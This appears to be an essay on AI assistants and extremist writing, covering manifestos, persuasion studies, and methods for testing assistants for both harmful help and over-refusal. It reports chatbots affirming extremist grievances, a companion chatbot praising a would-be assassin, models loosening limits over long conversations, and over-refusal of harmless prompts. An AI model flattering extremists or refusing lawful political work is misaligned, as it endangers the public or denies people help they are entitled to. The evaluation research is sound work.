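Sceptics can argue that the attack makes a manifesto famous, and that its prose hardly matters. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* brought Kaczynski's essay to the public for reasons other than the quality of his writing. Breivik's very long document borrows heavily from other writers. The Pirkkala attacker's page of bullet points, which the German broadcaster DW reports he wrote with ChatGPT's help, would have interested no newspaper without the stabbings. The Buffalo attacker found text to copy without AI.

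Another 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, gives this argument some indirect support. They tested messages written by 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones, and most of that advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. If that holds for extremist texts, an assistant would make an incoherent draft somewhat more persuasive but would add very little to a competent one.

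The argument is strongest for an attacker who will have an audience anyway, and weaker for a propagandist who never attacks anyone and has to attract readers with the text alone. Even for an attacker, fame better explains why people open a manifesto than why a few of them take its advice. Comparing manifestos from equally notorious attacks would help separate the effect of fame from the effect of the text, but there are too few such manifestos for a convincing result.

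AI could also increase the supply of propaganda. One person could produce hundreds of leaflets in an afternoon, and platforms would struggle to recognise them as versions of the same text. So far this seems mostly hypothetical. GNET found little evidence that terrorist and extremist material online has surged significantly, or that AI-made propaganda has resonated more with its audience. Most extremist movements already have more text than anyone reads. Broekaert and Clarke warn against assuming that a new technology must bring mass radicalisation, though they also note that extremists recruited through social media for years before platforms organised to stop them.

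Translation is more clearly useful to extremists. In 2019 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that sympathisers had translated the Christchurch manifesto into Russian and Ukrainian. They did this without a chatbot, but it took volunteers who knew both languages and were willing to do the work. An assistant removes that need, which matters most for languages with few such volunteers. The gain from translation depends more on the text and the reader than on style, so translation can still be harmful even though larger models have been found to write only slightly more persuasive messages.

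Tailoring a message to its reader has received more attention than the evidence justifies. The Atlantic Council warns that chatbots could adapt radical messages to each recruit's interests and grievances, leaving human recruiters to do only the final vetting. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversational experiments, personalising the argument added less than one point on average. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit in online debates among 900 people, where GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew details such as its opponent's age and politics. The two studies used different methods, and neither concerned violence. There seems to be better evidence that a conversation persuades more than a fixed text, since a model can answer the reader's own objections. I would therefore worry more about a chatbot that recruits people than about an assistant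 that polishes a pamphlet.

### The effect on the author

An assistant's help may also affect the person who asks for it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and a later survey found that their own opinions had moved towards it. The topic was mild, but someone drafting a manifesto usually spends far longer on it and already believes most of what it says.

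Chatbots can also flatter users who express extremist views. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) analysed about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to prompts expressing antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe company Gab.ai, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream systems. High-risk responses more often affirmed a conspiracy theory or grievance than urged violence, and companion chatbots were more likely than general assistants to offer uncritical sympathy. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation.

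Dukić and colleagues also found that the average risk score of mainstream systems rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 as conversations went on. Kowal and colleagues found that attempts to persuade became less frequent in long conversations, which tended to drift off the subject. The difference may come from the simulated users, since Kowal's rejected the harmful statement at the start, while Dukić's was already attracted to extremist ideas. It is easier to agree with the second user, whose situation is closer to that of a person writing a manifesto.

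The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against extremist content, has built a test for this risk called Elevate. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice explains that earlier safety work focused on practical help such as attack planning. Elevate covers 11 chatbots and includes conversations in which a user expresses a grievance, to see whether the model makes the grievance more ideological. Human judges decide by majority whether a model fails, because people disagree about where harm begins.

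That disagreement would be acute in political writing. If the families of Tarn Quay want help describing what the port company did to them, a good editor has to take their grievance seriously and make it clearer. The danger begins when the assistant supplies reasons why the directors deserve to suffer, or praises the courage of an author who is already talking about a final act.

Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot girlfriend that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. But he had been looking for ways to get close to the royal family before he created the chatbot, so it can't have given him the original idea. We can't tell from one case whether its approval kept him going.

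### The links between text and violence

An assistant's help with a text can contribute to an attack only through several steps, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some assistants argue for violence on instruction | Measured directly, with very different rates for different models |
| AI-written arguments change readers' stated opinions | Large experiments, all on questions far from terrorism |
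| AI increases the amount or appeal of extremist propaganda | Little evidence so far |
| Attackers borrow from earlier manifestos | Well documented |
| Reading a manifesto leads someone to attack | A few cases, including the Norwegian who reportedly decided to act after reading one |
| Better prose makes such an attack more likely | Assumed |
| An assistant's approval makes an author more likely to attack | Assumed, with some suggestive cases |

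Recent plots don't show whether AI-written propaganda leads to harm. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It deliberately focuses on planning and preparation and leaves out propaganda. A plotter's questions to a chatbot about explosives are evidence that he wanted practical help, but they don't show that a better-written manifesto would have changed anything.

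A developer doesn't need to prove every step from a text to a killing before refusing to write a celebration of murder. Few people with a lawful purpose need a finished one rather than analysis, quotation or a partial draft. Refusing therefore does little harm, and even a small chance of contributing to a killing can justify it. That chance isn't enough to justify refusing to help with the tenants' rent strike or the flyer against a king, because refusing would harm many people and the text doesn't call for violence.

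## Testing an assistant for both errors

A developer who wants an assistant to refuse celebrations of murder but still write flyers against kings has to test for both, because a single score can hide either failure. If a test consists of 900 lawful leaflets and 100 attack manifestos, an assistant that writes everything scores 90 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, an assistant that refuses everything gets the same score. Developers can avoid this by reporting the two error rates separately, or by pairing each lawful request with a violent counterpart and giving credit only when the assistant handles both correctly. With paired scoring, an assistant that always helps or always refuses scores zero.

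### From trigger words to policy areas

Researchers first built such tests to catch models that reacted to single words. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Several leading models wrongly refused such prompts, and the researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. One version of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, claiming the question was not meaningful.

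*OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generated about 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. A developer who chose models using only the toxic prompts would have picked some of those most prone to over-refusal.

Current tests still measure both errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without added instructions, the model avoided helping with 94.7 per cent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's own app, where the model first receives the company's instructions, it avoided helping with 99.5 per cent of the harmful requests but refused 0.34 per cent of the harmless ones.

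Very little of this material is political drafting. XSTest's safe prompts include puns, figures of speech and questions about historical events, and OR-Bench's categories include violence, hate and privacy, but neither has a category for political writing. Anthropic's test comes closer, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections, based on patterns in real use. Without added instructions, the model refused none of the harmless requests and failed on one of the harmful ones. That is an excellent result, but answering a question about an election is a different task from helping to write a strike declaration that calls the landlord a parasite.

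### Matched pairs

A developer can learn more from matched pairs, which are requests that differ in only one respect. The simplest pairs swap the cause, the country or the side. For example, the Tarn Quay declaration could be paired with one from dockers who want the port to grow and are boycotting the town's fish market. The two declarations would be equally long and angry, so if an assistant regularly helps one side and not the other, the politics are the likely reason.

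A model may answer the same request differently on two attempts, so different answers to one pair of requests prove nothing. Suppose a developer requests 200 pairs of flyers that differ only in whether the protest is in Thailand or Britain. The model writes both flyers in 150 pairs and refuses both in 20. In the other 30, it refuses only the Thai flyer 22 times and only the British one 8 times. If the country made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the country probably matters.

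Some unequal treatment is right, since only the Thai flyer needs a legal warning. The developer should record separately whether the user got the flyer and whether the assistant added a warning.

Other pairs differ only in that one version calls for violence. In one version the families of Tarn Quay boycott the dock, and in the other they argue that a director must die. The peaceful version needs an extra sentence too, so that the model can't tell the two apart by length. Testers can also write each version twice, once furiously and once courteously. A model that judges by tone will then get two of the four wrong, refusing the furious boycott and helping with the courteous call to kill.

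### The political tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tests whether Claude treats political opponents equally by giving it pairs of prompts from users with opposing views. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with requests that include persuasive essays, funny stories and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for even-handedness, which meant checking whether both sides got help of similar depth and quality. It also recorded refusals and whether each reply acknowledged opposing views.

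Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 without added instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests to write humorous political stories and to convince the user of a position. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions, so these figures describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

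The refusal rate matters as much as the headline score. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be reluctant to write rhetoric that people could use for "political ads or propaganda". A model could show that reluctance by refusing to help campaigners of every party, and a comparison of the two sides would show no favouritism.

OpenAI's test measures something further from drafting. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political positions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

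- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing without a valid reason

On a scale where 0 is best, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

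These are sensible standards for answering a question, but some are wrong for a leaflet. A tenant who asks for a rent-strike declaration, for example, wants the assistant to amplify his view. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias, but most of the responses it counted had nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10 per cent of the political responses could be biased under that estimate.

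One objection is that both companies chose the topics, wrote the prompts and graded the answers with their own models, at a time when they had a lot to gain from a good result. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 US executive order aimed at keeping "woke" AI out of government. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign on the subject.

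Anthropic's partial answer was to publish its prompts and grading instructions and have GPT-5 regrade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's own models didn't come first. But a second grader doesn't help if the requests are poorly chosen. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, at 9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent. On the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks about countries with permissive speech laws, Llama refused none and Claude refused 16 per cent. Anthropic's prompts were mostly about American policy debates, while the Board's criticised named leaders and governments. That difference was apparently enough to reverse the order. An outside organisation should therefore choose at least some of the requests.

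### Auditing the published rules

*SpecEval* was an outside audit by researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech. They took 118 rules from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each rule, and had three models judge whether the replies complied. The compliance rate was 84 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's rules, 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's (the paper's introduction gives 79), and 64 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's.

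All three models are now old, and the gaps between companies are less informative than they look. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on a research chatbot called Sparrow, and it isn't clear that Google ever meant Gemini to follow them. The researchers deliberately kept a mix of prompts that GPT-4.1 had handled well and prompts it had handled badly, so ordinary users would probably see fewer violations.

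The more serious limit for political writing is that only 20 prompts tested OpenAI's rule on extremist content. A model could follow the rule in all 20 and still have a true failure rate of 14 per cent.

The audit also found a problem with using rules as grading instructions. One OpenAI rule required models to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend beside a swimming pool, the models explained how, and all the judges marked this as a violation. A judge that applied a ban on promoting crime just as literally would fail an assistant for helping with a sit-in. A developer should read a sample of the failures before trusting such a score.

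### How many requests a test needs

If a model refuses 28 of 200 lawful requests, its refusal rate is 14 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

That is precise enough to show that the model has a problem, but not that a rival with 11 per cent is better.

Comparing models on rare failures takes far more prompts. To tell a 1 per cent failure rate from a 2 per cent rate, a developer needs about 2,300 prompts for each model. With that many, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (its "power") and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If the worse model also fails on three-quarters of the prompts the better one fails, about 1,200 are enough.

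A perfect score on 300 prompts doesn't rule out a failure rate near 1 per cent, because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer who demanded a perfect score before every release would also, about a quarter of the time, reject a model that fails only once in 1,000 requests. It is better to read each failure and judge how serious it is. Writing a complete case for killing a minority should stop a release, while leaving one ambiguous sentence in a leaflet probably shouldn't.

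A reasonable plan for testing political writing might look like this:

| Part of the test | Size | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful leaflets, letters and declarations | 200 | The refusal rate, to within about 5 points if it is near 14 per cent |
| Pairs that swap the cause, country or side | 300 pairs for each kind of swap | A 5-point difference in refusals, about four times in five, if one pair in ten gets unequal treatment |
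| Pairs that add a call to violence | 300 pairs | With no failures on the violent versions, a true failure rate below about 1 per cent |
| The same lawful requests to the old and new model | 1,200 to 2,300 | Whether refusals have risen from 1 to 2 per cent |
| Long conversations | 100 innocent and 100 dangerous | With no failures in either group, a true rate below about 3 per cent for that group |

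These sample sizes assume that the requests are independent. Asking 60 questions five times each produces 300 replies, but if the model always answers a question the same way, they contain no more information than 60 replies. The same problem arises when a developer makes 300 leaflets by changing only the town name.

Running the models costs little. *SpecEval* spent about 60 dollars generating replies from all 16 models and 25 dollars judging them. Most of the budget should therefore go to people. Tenants' groups, trade unions, churches and campaigners from the left and right could supply real drafts, which tend to be messier than anything a model invents. The developer should keep part of the set secret, because a company can easily tune a model to do well on prompts it has seen.

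### Grading partial help

Many political drafts call for partial help, which graders can't record if their only options are "refused" and "complied". With the climate group, for example, the assistant should write the invitation to the sit-in, leave out the call to disable bulldozers, and tell the group what it left out. One grader could mark that reply as a refusal and another as help with a harmful text.

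Developers grade partial help differently from test to test. In its new test on influence operations, Anthropic counts partial assistance towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing. This makes sense for networks of fake citizens, since half a list of invented people is useful to a propagandist. But in its election tests, Anthropic praises the model for completing the legitimate part of a request. For example, the model wrote a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling locations, but left out the call's script because it would work just as well outside the novel.

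To avoid this confusion, a developer can decide before the test which parts of each request the assistant should write and which it should leave out. The grader then records how many of the permitted parts are present, whether any forbidden parts are present, and whether the assistant said what it had left out. Anthropic's reviewers also found a failure that such a list would catch. The model kept refusing to make a roster of fake supporters, but explained how to make one while refusing.

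An assistant can also write the flyer badly. Counting refusals won't show that it gave one side three specific complaints and the other a paragraph about the importance of dialogue. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite but never did what the user asked, or in which one side got noticeably weaker arguments. Claude marked those pairs down. For leaflets, graders could compare the two versions with the names hidden and decide which would persuade more readers. They should count unrequested caveats as a fault. A rent-strike leaflet is worse if it also presents the landlord's case, although Anthropic treats acknowledging the other side as a sign of balance.

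### When the graders disagree

People disagree about such judgements more than models do. Anthropic found that human graders agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time in a comparison similar to its paired test. Models may agree more because they apply the instructions more consistently, but they may also make the same mistakes.

Simple agreement rates can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fail 5 of the same 100 replies, but only one reply is failed by both. They agree on 92 replies overall, even though each fails four that the other passes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.16 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

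The human raters in *SpecEval* agreed even less. Three people judged 60 replies, and the kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. *SpecEval* attributes this partly to the rarity of failures. Its model judges agreed with the human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, but agreement with such inconsistent raters is weak evidence that the judges are reliable.

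A developer should measure how often reviewers agree on a sample in which about half the replies are suspected failures, and have them discuss the cases they disagree on. Often they disagree because the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix it by stating, for instance, whether damage to an empty bulldozer counts as violence. If careful reviewers still disagree, the developer should report those cases separately, because counting them as failures would push the model towards one side of a reasonable dispute.

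### Testing over long conversations

If failures were independent, a model that fails on 1 per cent of messages would fail at least once in 26 per cent of 30-message conversations. In practice they aren't independent, because a user can build on concessions in the model's earlier replies.

To test long conversations, Anthropic has experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 did worse on violent extremism than Mythos 5. It was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set. Anthropic says the instructions in its app partly correct these faults, so a business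 that builds its own product on the model needs to run its own test.

Anthropic's influence-operations test generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. A developer learns less from those 160 conversations than from 160 different scenarios, for the same reason that repeated prompts are less informative than different ones.

The simulated users in these tests gradually reveal a harmful purpose. A developer also needs long conversations in which an innocent user looks increasingly suspicious. A novelist might spend forty messages on a killer's childhood and then ask the assistant to write his last letter. A campaigner might name a company director, give the date of a demonstration and joke about ending up in jail herself. If the assistant becomes suspicious of the campaigner at message 30, a test made only of single requests won't detect it.

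### Setting a threshold when the errors have different costs

Once a developer knows both error rates, it still has to decide how many lawful requests it would refuse to prevent one harmful text. Let *p* be the probability that a request is for a harmful text, *R* the cost of refusing a lawful request and *H* the cost of helping with a harmful one. Refusing is better when

*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*)

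Rearranging the comparison from the river manifesto gives a threshold for refusal. If helping with a harmful text is 99 times as bad as refusing a lawful one, the assistant should refuse when the probability that the text is harmful exceeds 1 in 100. To convert a classifier's score into that probability, the developer has to check what share of real drafts with that score people judge to be harmful.

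Anthropic measured Claude's error rates with and without the app's instructions. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 of a million drafting requests are for text that urges or celebrates violence. At Anthropic's rates, the instructions would prevent about 97 harmful replies and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or 35 refusals for each harmful reply prevented. They are therefore worth adding if one harmful reply is more than 35 times as bad as one wrong refusal, as it surely is when the reply is a polished call to murder. The real ratio is probably lower, because Anthropic's harmless prompts were all on sensitive subjects and most leaflets are not. But its tests covered everything from drugs to eating disorders, so a developer would need the rates for political writing before relying on this estimate.

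The harm from a wrong decision also depends on how the assistant replies. A campaigner loses much less if the assistant leaves out one paragraph and says so than if it refuses the whole leaflet, so the assistant can reasonably cut a passage on weaker suspicion than it would need to refuse everything.

An assistant that minimises the total harm from both errors can still be unfair. If one lawful request in 1,000 concerns Thailand, refusing all of them raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. The developer should also set a limit for each country, language and political side, such as a refusal rate no more than 5 percentage points above the average, and test enough requests from each group to enforce it.
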